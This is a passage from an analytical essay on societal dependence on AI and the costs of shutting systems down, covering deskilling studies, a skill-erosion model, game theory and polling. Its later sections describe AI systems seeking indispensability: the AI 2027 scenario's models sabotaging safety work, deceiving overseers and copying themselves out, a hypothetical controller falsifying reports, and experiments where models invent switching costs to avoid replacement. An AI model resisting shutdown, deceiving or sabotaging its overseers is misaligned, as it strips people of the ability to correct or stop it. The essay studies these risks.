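*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a larger and longer study, which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After they began using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the difference may come from which students took it up.

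Adults can do worse on their own after only minutes of AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57%, while the others solved 74%.

That comparison had a flaw. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve basic fractions, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. In a repeat with 585 people, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71% against 77%. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

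However, participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it solved 89%, well above the group that never had it. AI help can't explain that difference, so the groups probably differed in other ways, such as motivation. Fifteen minutes is also too short to forget fractions, so people who copied answers more likely missed the practice or lost the will to try. Either effect could make the first days after a shutdown harder, but the result is weak evidence about what years of AI use would do.

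The size of the effect varied in other experiments from 2026. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes one in which Anthropic had 52 software engineers do an unfamiliar coding task. In a quiz afterward, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the rest 67%. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with discs on 64 squares. AI help raised the number of discs they held from about 22 to 27. When they later played alone, they did about as well as people who had never had help.

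### An accounting firm that lost a skill without noticing

The experiments test individuals for minutes or weeks. An accounting firm offers evidence about a whole organization over more than a decade, although its software was not AI. The software tracked clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm dropped it during a reorganization, the accountants couldn't do the work themselves, which caused major problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

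Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, present such automation as a cause of self-reinforcing skill loss. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, calls the deskilling latent because nobody could see it while the software was running. *AI as Teammate* is more hopeful, treating deskilling as easy to detect because people do worse on tests they used to pass. But such tests reveal deskilling only if people take them without the AI.

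Good results with AI can hide how poorly people would do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without it. A forecast based on their earlier scores was too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. A manager who judged a department's ability to work without AI by its everyday results could overestimate it in the same way.

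The accounting firm's case supports the second premise by showing that an organization can become dependent without intending to or knowing it. But it involves only one firm and one task, and both the firm and its staff found ways to recover. Other firms could presumably still do the work. If a whole profession had given up a task, there would be nobody to hire or learn from.

### A model of lost skill

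Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to ask when a whole society might lose a skill for good. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, also from 0 to 1. Skill changes over time t according to this equation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The terms before the minus sign describe learning, and α sets its speed. The factor 1 − D appears because people learn only from tasks they do themselves. They learn faster when they already have some skill to build on, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows people with no skill to start again, for example through schooling. The terms after the minus sign describe forgetting, which happens at a speed set by β and increases as people delegate more.

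Delegation follows a separate equation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as human skill, H. The difference K − H pushes delegation up when the AI is better than people and down when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly people respond to that difference. Social pressure, with strength δ, also pushes delegation up. D̄ is the average delegation in society, which equals D if everyone behaves alike. The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

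When K is below 1, the model has two stable states, one where people have full skill and delegate nothing, and another where they have no skill and delegate everything. Which one a society ends up in depends on how much skill it has and how much it delegates at the start. At K = 1, the full-skill state stops being stable, leaving only the no-skill state.

The threshold near 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people whose behavior follows these rules with some random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and about 0.05 at 0.95. Random variation pushes people toward full delegation before K reaches 1. When Park and colleagues changed the other settings, the threshold ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

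They also simulated a rule that makes people do some tasks without AI. With K at 0.90, doing 20% of tasks unaided raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. That is a 92% increase, but it does not preserve what their introduction calls "the majority of human capability". The simulated people started at about 0.8 and ended with less than a third of full skill. To keep more than half, they had to do 40% of tasks unaided, equivalent to two days in a five-day week.

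### How far the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β for several fields, using one measured decline in each. From the Polish colonoscopy study they took a relative fall of 21% in twelve weeks, which gives a β of 0.02 per week. A curve with one adjustable parameter can fit any single measurement, so the fit is not evidence that the curve has the right shape. Their calculation also leaves out learning and treats exposure to AI as continuous, although the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later procedures without it.

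A broader test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The skill equation closely fits 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with only three adjustable numbers. But Park and colleagues used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and teenagers may be online for many reasons besides getting help with mathematics. Nearly all the scores date from before AI chatbots were common, and curriculum changes and the pandemic may have affected them. Park and colleagues accept that these data can't establish a cause. They also say current evidence supports their rates of decline but not a sudden collapse, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

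If the threshold is real, AI passed it some time ago. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's test scores by those of human experts. By that measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 on a lower estimate of its bar exam result, and later models reached 0.94 to 0.96. The skill losses researchers have since measured are far smaller than the near-total collapse in the simulation. The model could still be right, because a collapse could take many years and the paper doesn't say how long one step of the simulation lasts. Test scores may also exaggerate how well AI does real work, as Park and colleagues point out.

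### Whether lost skill would come back

In the model, lost skills can't be recovered in any useful time, which is its most alarming result for the dependence argument. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They put the recovery time at about 1/(αε), or 100/α with ε at 0.01, which comes to 2,000 steps at their usual α of 0.05.

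Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If AI disappears, D is 0, forgetting stops and the equation becomes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

At zero skill, learning proceeds at the very slow rate αε. The estimate of 100/α assumes that it stays that slow. But people learn faster as they regain skill, and by the time they reach 10% they are learning about ten times as fast as at the start. Solving the equation for the time needed to get from a starting skill H₀ to one half gives:

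time = [ln(0.51/0.50) − ln((H₀ + 0.01)/(1 − H₀))] / (1.01α)

| Starting skill | Time to reach half | Steps if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6/α | 92 |
| 0.01 | 3.9/α | 78 |
| 0.10 | 2.1/α | 42 |
| 0.30 | 0.8/α | 17 |

Recovery takes five to six times as long when starting from nothing as when starting from 0.30. This slowdown is real, but it is a small fraction of the one Park and colleagues describe. Elsewhere, their paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which matches the table's figure for a start at 0.01.

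They also say that skill recovers orders of magnitude more slowly than it is lost. But at the forgetting rate they usually use, 0.03, people who delegated everything would take about 154 steps to fall from full skill to 0.01, and about half as long to get back to half of full skill.

The school data give little support to the claim about centuries, because they imply that people would lose little skill to begin with. If the estimated rates are yearly, the forgetting rate of 0.004 means that a decade of delegating everything would remove only about 4% of people's skill. Recovery from zero to half would take about 350 years at the estimated learning rate of 0.013, but people would be far from zero after a decade.

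In the model, mostly social pressure keeps people in the no-skill state. Even if the AI couldn't do anything (K = 0), people with no skill would still delegate every task to it because everyone else does. If there were also no social pressure (δ = 0), they would start taking tasks back as soon as they had any skill. The model therefore suggests why people might not give up AI voluntarily. It doesn't show that they would fail to relearn after a shutdown, because a shutdown forces delegation to zero whatever their neighbors do.

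The second premise holds even if recovery takes three years rather than centuries, because patients who need their scans read this week can't wait that long. But the corrected times weaken the fifth premise, that nobody can bring the withdrawal cost back down in the time that remains. An organization that began training people while its AI was still running could rebuild much of its lost skill before needing it.

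### Whether delegation or poor judgment comes first

The simulated people in Park and colleagues' model start out skilled and lose their skill by delegating. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance, Circa 2049* (2026) describes a similar sequence. In Sahoo's account, governments hand more decisions to AI because it is more efficient than people. People then lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, which makes it harder to resist handing over more, and eventually they can't change course.

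One critic accepts that chain but argues that people's ability to judge public questions was already declining, and that this decline has shaped how readily they delegate to AI. For example, the share of American adults at or below the lowest numbered level of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. AI chatbots became popular only at the end of that period, so they can't have caused most of the change.

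The critic concedes that literacy is only one indicator of judgment. The figures also don't show that weaker readers hand more of their decisions to AI, a link the critic's argument depends on. In any case, the two accounts are compatible. In Park and colleagues' second equation, delegation grows with the gap between the AI's capability and people's own, so a society that starts with less skill will hand over its work sooner.

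The order affects which remedies would work. If Sahoo is right, keeping people in practice could protect both their skills and their judgment. If judgment was already failing, practice and spare staff would make withdrawing AI less disruptive, but the officials deciding whether to stop a system could still misjudge the danger.

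## Why stopping alone is costly: rivals, investors and voters

The third premise of the dependence argument is that stopping alone would hurt any company or country too much for it to do so. Even a government that could keep its hospitals and banks working through a shutdown might refuse to order one, because a rival would keep its AI running and pull ahead. A simple game with made-up numbers shows how this problem interacts with dependence.

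### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries run AI systems that might cause a disaster, and each must decide whether to stop them. A country that stops loses d, its withdrawal cost. If both stop, each gains 10 in safety and ends up with 10 − d.

If only one country stops, the world becomes slightly safer and both countries gain 2. The country that stopped still loses d, and it loses another 8 as its rival pulls ahead economically and militarily, so it ends up with 2 − d − 8. The rival gains another 3 from its lead and ends up with 5. If neither stops, both get 0.

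| Withdrawal cost (d) | Both stop | Carry on while the rival stops | Stop while the rival carries on | Neither stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | −10 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | −12 | 0 |
| 11 | −1 | 5 | −17 | 0 |

Stopping alone is the worst result in every row, as the third premise implies, but the prospects for stopping together vary widely.

When d is 4, a country whose rival has stopped does better by stopping too, since 6 is more than 5. Both countries would keep an agreement once they trusted each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions. But stopping is the better choice for a country only if it thinks the probability that its rival will stop is above (6 + d)/11, which is 55% with no withdrawal cost and 91% when d is 4.

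When d is 6, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would still rather stop together than carry on together, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. Trust no longer helps, because a country certain that its rival had stopped would cheat. An agreement would need a penalty that lowers a cheating country's payoff by more than 1.

When d is 11, stopping together leaves each country at −1, which is worse than doing nothing, so no agreement is worth having, however good the inspectors are. Growing dependence therefore increases the losses from stopping and can also remove the reason to agree. Diplomats who could have reached a deal while d was 4 might find ten years later that no deal would leave their countries better off.

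The game assumes only two countries, which each act like a single person, choose once and at the same time, and depend on AI equally. If one had a d of 4 and the other a d of 6, the more dependent country would break the agreement, and the less dependent one would expect this and not stop either.

The most important assumption is the size of the safety gains. If leaders thought the disaster ten times as bad, a joint stop would be worth 100 − d to each country, and a lone stop would give both countries a gain of 20. A country with a d of 4 would then get 8 by stopping alone and 0 if both carried on, so it would stop alone and the third premise would fail. The premise holds again if the rival's systems alone are as likely to cause the disaster as both countries' systems together, because a lone stop then adds almost no safety.

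### What researchers' models add

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race toward superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work). It assigns racing a 15% risk of catastrophe. In some versions of the model both states race, and in others both pause. In still others, a pause depends on trust, or the leading state pauses while the other races to overtake it.

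Their formulas show how much harder it is to stop alone. If two evenly matched states are fairly sure what superintelligence requires and expect the winner to take everything, a joint pause can hold when a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. For one state to pause while its rival races, the catastrophe has to be at least about 8.9 times as bad. These thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 when the states are less certain what superintelligence requires, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. A leader who fears extinction could easily consider it more than nine times as bad as victory is good, so stopping alone can be rational even at the highest of these thresholds.

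However, the model has no withdrawal cost, and its pause is closer to careful development than to a halt because it eventually allows one state to reach superintelligence safely. The post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) describes a simpler model, which can easily be extended to include a withdrawal cost. In the original version, a joint pause can hold once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a disaster. If D is nine times W, this threshold is 10%. Adding a withdrawal cost d for each side changes the threshold to (W + d)/(W + D), which is 20% if d equals W.

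*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race that runs for many rounds, with countries earning returns from AI along the way. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when faster development also increases those returns. The more of its income a country earns from each new generation of AI, the more it gives up in every year of restraint.

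*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that the race is a matter of trust and that states which care about survival should prefer to cooperate. Some company leaders talk as if they agree. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). This is weak evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt, because a company that planned to cheat could make the same offer. President Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The American officials in Christiano's 2021 story have much the same fear, that a country which stopped alone would become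 militarily irrelevant.

### How inspections could turn a lone stop into a joint one

Verification lets each side check that the other has stopped, which shortens how long a cheating country can benefit. Suppose inspectors catch the cheating country a quarter of the way through a planned stop, the honest country switches its AI back on, and gains and losses build up evenly over time. The cheating country ends up with 1.25 instead of 5. With d at 4, the honest country loses 2.5 instead of 10, and the confidence each side needs before stopping falls from 91% to about 34%.

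Inspections would also resolve the prisoner's dilemma when d is 6, because the payoff is 4 for stopping together and only 1.25 for cheating. They would make no difference when d is 11. Inspections help less if a cheater can gain a permanent lead before anyone notices.

Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept comparable inspections of AI today, especially at military data centers, but thinks they might if they came to see inspections as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. States could also learn a good deal without entering a site, by studying satellite images, power supplies and records of chip sales.

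The comparison with START has limits. Each side kept enough warheads to deter the other, so hiding a few more would have gained it little, whereas a small hidden AI project might gain it a great deal. Hospitals and banks also didn't depend on nuclear missiles, so giving some up barely affected ordinary people. The treaties therefore show that rivals can verify a joint stop, but they provide no evidence about a stop that would severely disrupt daily life.

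### Companies and investors who would lose money

Governments would also face opposition at home from people who would lose from a stop. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to believe strongly in what they are building and stand to gain enormously from it. The companies could also use their own AI systems to sway public opinion.

AI companies already try to influence elections. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs (political groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) that aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3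 million to support or oppose a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and who lost his primary.

But the money went to both sides. Leading the Future, which got much of its funding from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company, opposes state regulation, while Public First welcomes it. Leading the Future had also spent only $7.4 million on the general election by late October and still had $34 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs then lost. Their losses may have had nothing to do with AI, but they give little support to the idea that AI companies can already buy the election results they want. Barnett also considers the companies' influence easier to reverse than society's dependence on AI.

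The companies would have much more reason to spend if a government proposed a shutdown. If an order to stop halved the value of a company worth $1.75 trillion on the stock market, its shareholders would lose $875 billion. Some of those shareholders would be people saving for retirement through funds that buy shares in every large company, including people who have never used AI.

Adding the shareholders' loss to the customers' loss in the withdrawal cost would partly count the same thing twice, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect the company to make from its customers. The shareholders' loss would still matter politically, because shareholders could see exactly how much money they had lost, while nobody would know whether the stop had saved their life.

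Money already committed to future AI creates opposition even to a narrow stop. Roussel and colleagues mention a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. Investors in new data centers are counting on AI to keep improving, as Barnett notes, so even a halt to frontier training would upset them. If a government also switched off models that people use for work or companionship, it would anger those users too.

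### Governments that live on AI revenue

A government may also come to depend on revenue from AI. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago starts from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with plentiful oil or minerals to serve their ordinary citizens less well than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to educate people or keep them in work. Drago argues that governments and companies funded by AI will face the same incentives, with more at stake.

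Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) describes how this might begin. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then lay off increasingly senior staff as AI improves. As people's work brings in less, the powerful have less reason to invest in them, and those who already own capital keep their position for good.

The immediate problem in a shutdown would be the budget. A government that got 2% of its revenue from AI companies could probably borrow to cover the loss for a year, but one that got 40% would have to find other money for pensions and soldiers' pay, just as people who had lost their AI services were asking for help. Its citizens would also have less to bargain with if they wanted AI switched off, which is close to the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

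Norway is a counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil and still spends heavily on its citizens, who already had a working democracy when companies found the oil. That suggests strong institutions can resist the incentive, although Norway also still needs its citizens to work. The United States isn't in the position Drago and Laine describe either, since most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's incomes and wages. Their argument gives reason to expect trouble later, and a government could reduce that risk by saving AI revenue for emergencies instead of spending it every year.

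Drago and Laine don't recommend a pause, because they fear that locking AI down would concentrate it in a few hands and so bring on the curse. They would rather develop technical safeguards against catastrophe. Their objection is stronger against a partial stop, in which a government keeps using AI that it denies to everyone else, than against a joint stop that binds governments too.

### What voters would accept

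In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was moving too fast and 8% said it was moving too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said it was moving too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives almost the same overall figure, 63%, for February.

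Many also support a pause. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. In a Data for Progress survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal, according to Common Dreams. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found 67% in favor of a temporary pause and 16% against.

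Voters may tolerate acting alone better than the third premise assumes. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead as a result. Balara's (2025) *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. But Swartz also reports that most voters in 2025 wanted America to keep its lead, and accepting stricter rules in a survey is much easier than accepting a real military disadvantage.

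These questions mostly concern how quickly companies should build new AI. People can support a pause in development without giving up anything they use now. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but voters can want an off switch without wanting anyone to use it. The polls are therefore much better evidence that governments could halt frontier training than that they could halt inference.

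Opinion about AI also has to compete with other issues before it changes policy. In Labow's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so voters who want restraint may not know whom to vote for. Local politics has moved faster. According to Sanders's office, more than 100 American communities had temporarily banned new data centers by March 2026. These bans are small examples of stopping alone, because each community knew that the company could build in the next county. Communities could accept that because they avoided local problems, such as pressure on the power supply, and could still use AI that ran elsewhere. A national bill to pause data centers had much less success. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, Daly, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber.

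Job losses could add to the pressure. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a March Ipsos survey in which almost 75% of Americans wanted the government to act to prevent them. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver who imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Drivers who had just lost their jobs to such trucks would have good reason to support restraint, and they would also be the people to replace the trucks if the government took them off the road. A company that automated last year could probably hire many of its drivers back. After fifteen years, most of them would have retired, and fewer voters would remember people doing the job.

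## Dependence that nobody intends and indispensability that is sought

A trucking company that automates and then loses its drivers to retirement becomes dependent on AI without anybody intending it. But a company that sells AI may gain from being hard to leave, and an AI system might try to make itself hard to replace. The difference matters to an operator because rebuilding a way to work without AI is much easier when neither the seller nor the system is resisting.

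### Four sources of dependence

Dependence on AI probably comes most often from ordinary adoption. People use AI because it is cheaper or better, then stop paying for a fallback they never use. AI agents can deepen this dependence by accident. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026), a paper on software that AI writes, describes a hypothetical coding agent that must connect a program producing decimals to one that accepts only whole numbers. A human programmer might persuade a colleague to change one program. The agent remembers nothing beyond its current task and can't negotiate, so it inserts a small program that rounds the numbers. Months later, another agent fails to recognize this as a stopgap and builds something more complicated around it. After enough repairs like these, people may no longer understand the software well enough to take it over.

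*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a milder case from a real insurance business, where separate agents for car, home and life policies ran in sequence. The arrangement worked, but changing one step could mean rechecking the whole chain.

Dependence can also grow through selection, as operators remove the systems that are easy to remove and keep the rest. Suppose a company has 100 AI systems, half of them easy to remove, and each year it drops 30% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. After five years, 47 remain, 39 of them hard to remove. Protests can have a similar effect. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users complained, and *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that some of them had built their work around it. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's 2019 essay would also survive this selection if people found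 them too useful to drop.

A supplier may build lock-in for profit. It could offer a hospital a discount for closing its own department, or store the hospital's records in a format that only its model handles well. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that armed forces convert every model's output to a common format, keep their rules on escalation outside the supplier's software and plan for working with a reduced system. These steps would let an army replace one company's model with another's. They would help less if the army had to stop using AI altogether, unless the reduced system worked without AI.

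Sought indispensability is dependence that an AI system or its seller creates on purpose. A seller may deliberately lock in its customers, or an AI system may make itself hard to remove so that nobody stops it.

Ordinary adoption is enough for the dependence argument, because all its premises can be true while everyone acts in good faith. The reason to consider a shutdown could be a design flaw or a criminal's misuse of the system. The other sources of dependence mainly affect how fast it grows and how hard it is to see or reverse.

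| Source | Speed | Concealment | Resistance to remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adoption | As fast as fallbacks lapse | Nobody hides it, but people may not notice | Cost and neglect |
| Selection | Builds up over years of replacing systems | Nobody hides it, and the surviving systems look like successes | The easy removals are already over |
| Supplier lock-in | Faster, since the supplier can pay for it with discounts | The supplier may hide the cost of leaving | Contracts and lobbying, which laws can limit |
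| AI avoiding a stop | Potentially fastest, if the AI also advises on its own use | Deliberate, and may include false reports | The AI may undermine each new remedy |

### Two power grids

Two hypothetical countries run their power grids with AI controllers that balance supply and demand. Both have closed the control rooms where engineers could once do this by hand, and each would need two years to train a new team, so switching off either controller today would cause equally bad blackouts. On the first grid, which we can call the drift grid, managers stopped paying for a room that nobody used. On the second, the design grid, the controller worked toward the closure because an operator with no fallback would be unable to switch it off.

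An inspector trying to tell the two grids apart can't rely on who proposed closing the control room. The AI proposed it on the design grid, but it could have done the same on the drift grid if managers had asked for savings and closing the idle room was an obvious way to save money. A more careful AI on the design grid would have shown managers the room's costs every few months until one of them suggested closing it.

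The inspector could then check whether reports on the fallback were accurate. Suppose the design grid's controller reported that engineers failed a third of their drills when they had failed a tenth. The false report would be suspicious, but a manager on the drift grid who wanted the savings might have exaggerated too. The controller might not need to lie, because if it stopped giving the engineers difficult cases, they would get worse and it could report their decline truthfully.

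The most revealing evidence would come from trying to reduce the dependence. Suppose each country hires ten engineers and lets them run one region on Sundays. On the drift grid, they make beginners' mistakes, but fewer each month. On the design grid, sensor readings arrive late, and when the engineers fix that, a different fault appears.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much each finding should change the inspector's estimate. The inspector starts out thinking that the AI deliberately made 5% of such grids dependent on it. The table assumes that the findings are independent.

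| Finding | How often on drift grids | How often on design grids | Probability of design so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI proposed the closure | 30% | 90% | 14% |
| Reports made the engineers look worse than they were | 40% | 80% | 24% |
| New obstacles keep appearing during withdrawal | 5% | 60% | 79% |

From the paper records alone, the inspector should think drift about three times as likely as design. After the attempt at withdrawal, the inspector should think design more likely. But a controller that expected the trial might cooperate with it and wait for a more serious threat, and then the two grids would still look alike.

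Questioning the controllers may not help either, because both could give the inspector the same sensible-sounding reasons for keeping them running. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. When shutdown came up, the model cited unfinished work and knowledge of users that a replacement would lack. The researchers also wrote versions of the training answers with the model's personal stake removed, and at least one of these still recommended keeping the system and cited operational losses.

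The inspector would probably also use AI to read the records. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* points out that people need AI's help to keep up with checking AI, and that if they fall behind, they lose the tools they were relying on to catch up.

Withdrawing the controller would do equal harm on both grids today, but the two operators should respond differently. The drift grid's operator can safely ask the controller to help train engineers. On the design grid, the controller could sabotage the training, and its behavior is a reason to think disaster is more likely. That operator would need to rebuild the control room with equipment and advice that the controller can't influence.

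### A scenario in which an AI becomes too useful to stop

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI models to build the next. By June 2027 most of its human researchers can't usefully contribute. In September it runs 300,000 copies of a new model, Agent-4, which make a year's worth of progress on AI algorithms every week. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity, a natural choice because it is a superhuman hacker and China has already stolen an earlier model.

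Agent-4 is misaligned. It pursues success at its research and treats the company's rules on honesty as an annoyance. The safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work and asks to suspend it and bring back its predecessor, Agent-3. In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials takes up the decision. Worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

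In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain could restart Agent-3 as a fallback, but the committee fears losing its lead over China. The vote therefore illustrates the third premise of the dependence argument better than the second.

Deeper dependence comes afterward. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect it. By December, Agent-5 is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress, most of whom talk to it for hours a day. Losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it makes itself more useful and waits. In 2028 it transforms the economy and moves into the military. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling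 their future.

Agent-5 seeks to be indispensable, but it becomes so largely by doing excellent work, and it deceives people mainly about its aims. For example, it builds a tool for examining AI models that passes every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time in research. Only the group as a whole acts to preserve itself, so a test that threatened only one copy might not detect this behavior.

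In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the copies' shared memory, questions them separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models. The shutdown is feasible because those models exist, but OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. The next model, Safer-1, speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain needs Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because people working alone can't keep up.

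One reader doubted that OpenBrain could prepare to cut off the shared memory without alerting the system in charge of its cybersecurity. A co-author replied that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at company politics, but accepted that the objection could make this ending less likely. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written with the AI Futures Project team, explores what Agent-4 might do if it fought back. It removes incriminating evidence from its records and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The president still orders OpenBrain to terminate it. In China, another AI steers experts toward doubting the American evidence. Agent-4 copies itself to computers around the world before DeepCent fully shuts it down, so the American shutdown is feasible but no longer stops it.

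The forecasters have changed their dates several times since. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. By November progress seemed to be ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied mainly on a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, and calculated that AI was making one company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The scenario doesn't reach that speedup until five months later. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to align such a system.

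The AI Futures Project's milestones partly measure how much a company would lose by giving up AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A company could reach that point with its engineers still employed and able to take over some of the work. It would lose that fallback once it laid them off or they had gone too long without practice.

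### What tests of real models have found

No evaluation or system card (a company's report on a model's abilities and risks) from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a model encouraging people to rely on it so that it won't be replaced. The closest findings are of models that exaggerate the downsides of replacing them and chatbots that discourage people from leaving.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about software upgrades. In each one, a new AI system scored better than the old one, by about two percentage points on average. Every model made each decision twice, once as the old system and once as its replacement. A consistent model would make the same recommendation both times.

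Thirteen of the 23 models favored whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of the scenarios. The rate was 78% for a version of Grok 4 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models invented switching costs and operational risks when playing the old system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the replacement.

Some of this was ordinary caution, since models judging as outsiders also tended to keep the old system when the improvement was small. But as the improvement grew, the outsiders switched to the new system, while biased models in the old system's role still chose to keep it. Migliarini and colleagues see this as evidence of self-preservation, though they accept that the test measures choices and not motives. The models may have been playing the role they were given. Telling one model to accept replacement cut its rate from 77% to 32%. A low rate does not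 prove good judgment either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also agreed to be replaced by rivals with worse scores.

These models could argue about switching costs but had no chance to create any. An AI seeking to become indispensable would have to act much earlier, perhaps by taking over tasks until staff were out of practice. Common tests could miss this. A scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) lists resisting shutdown, escaping to other computers and making emotional appeals as self-preservation, but not making users reliant. A model that made users reliant and then accepted every request to shut down might get the best possible score.

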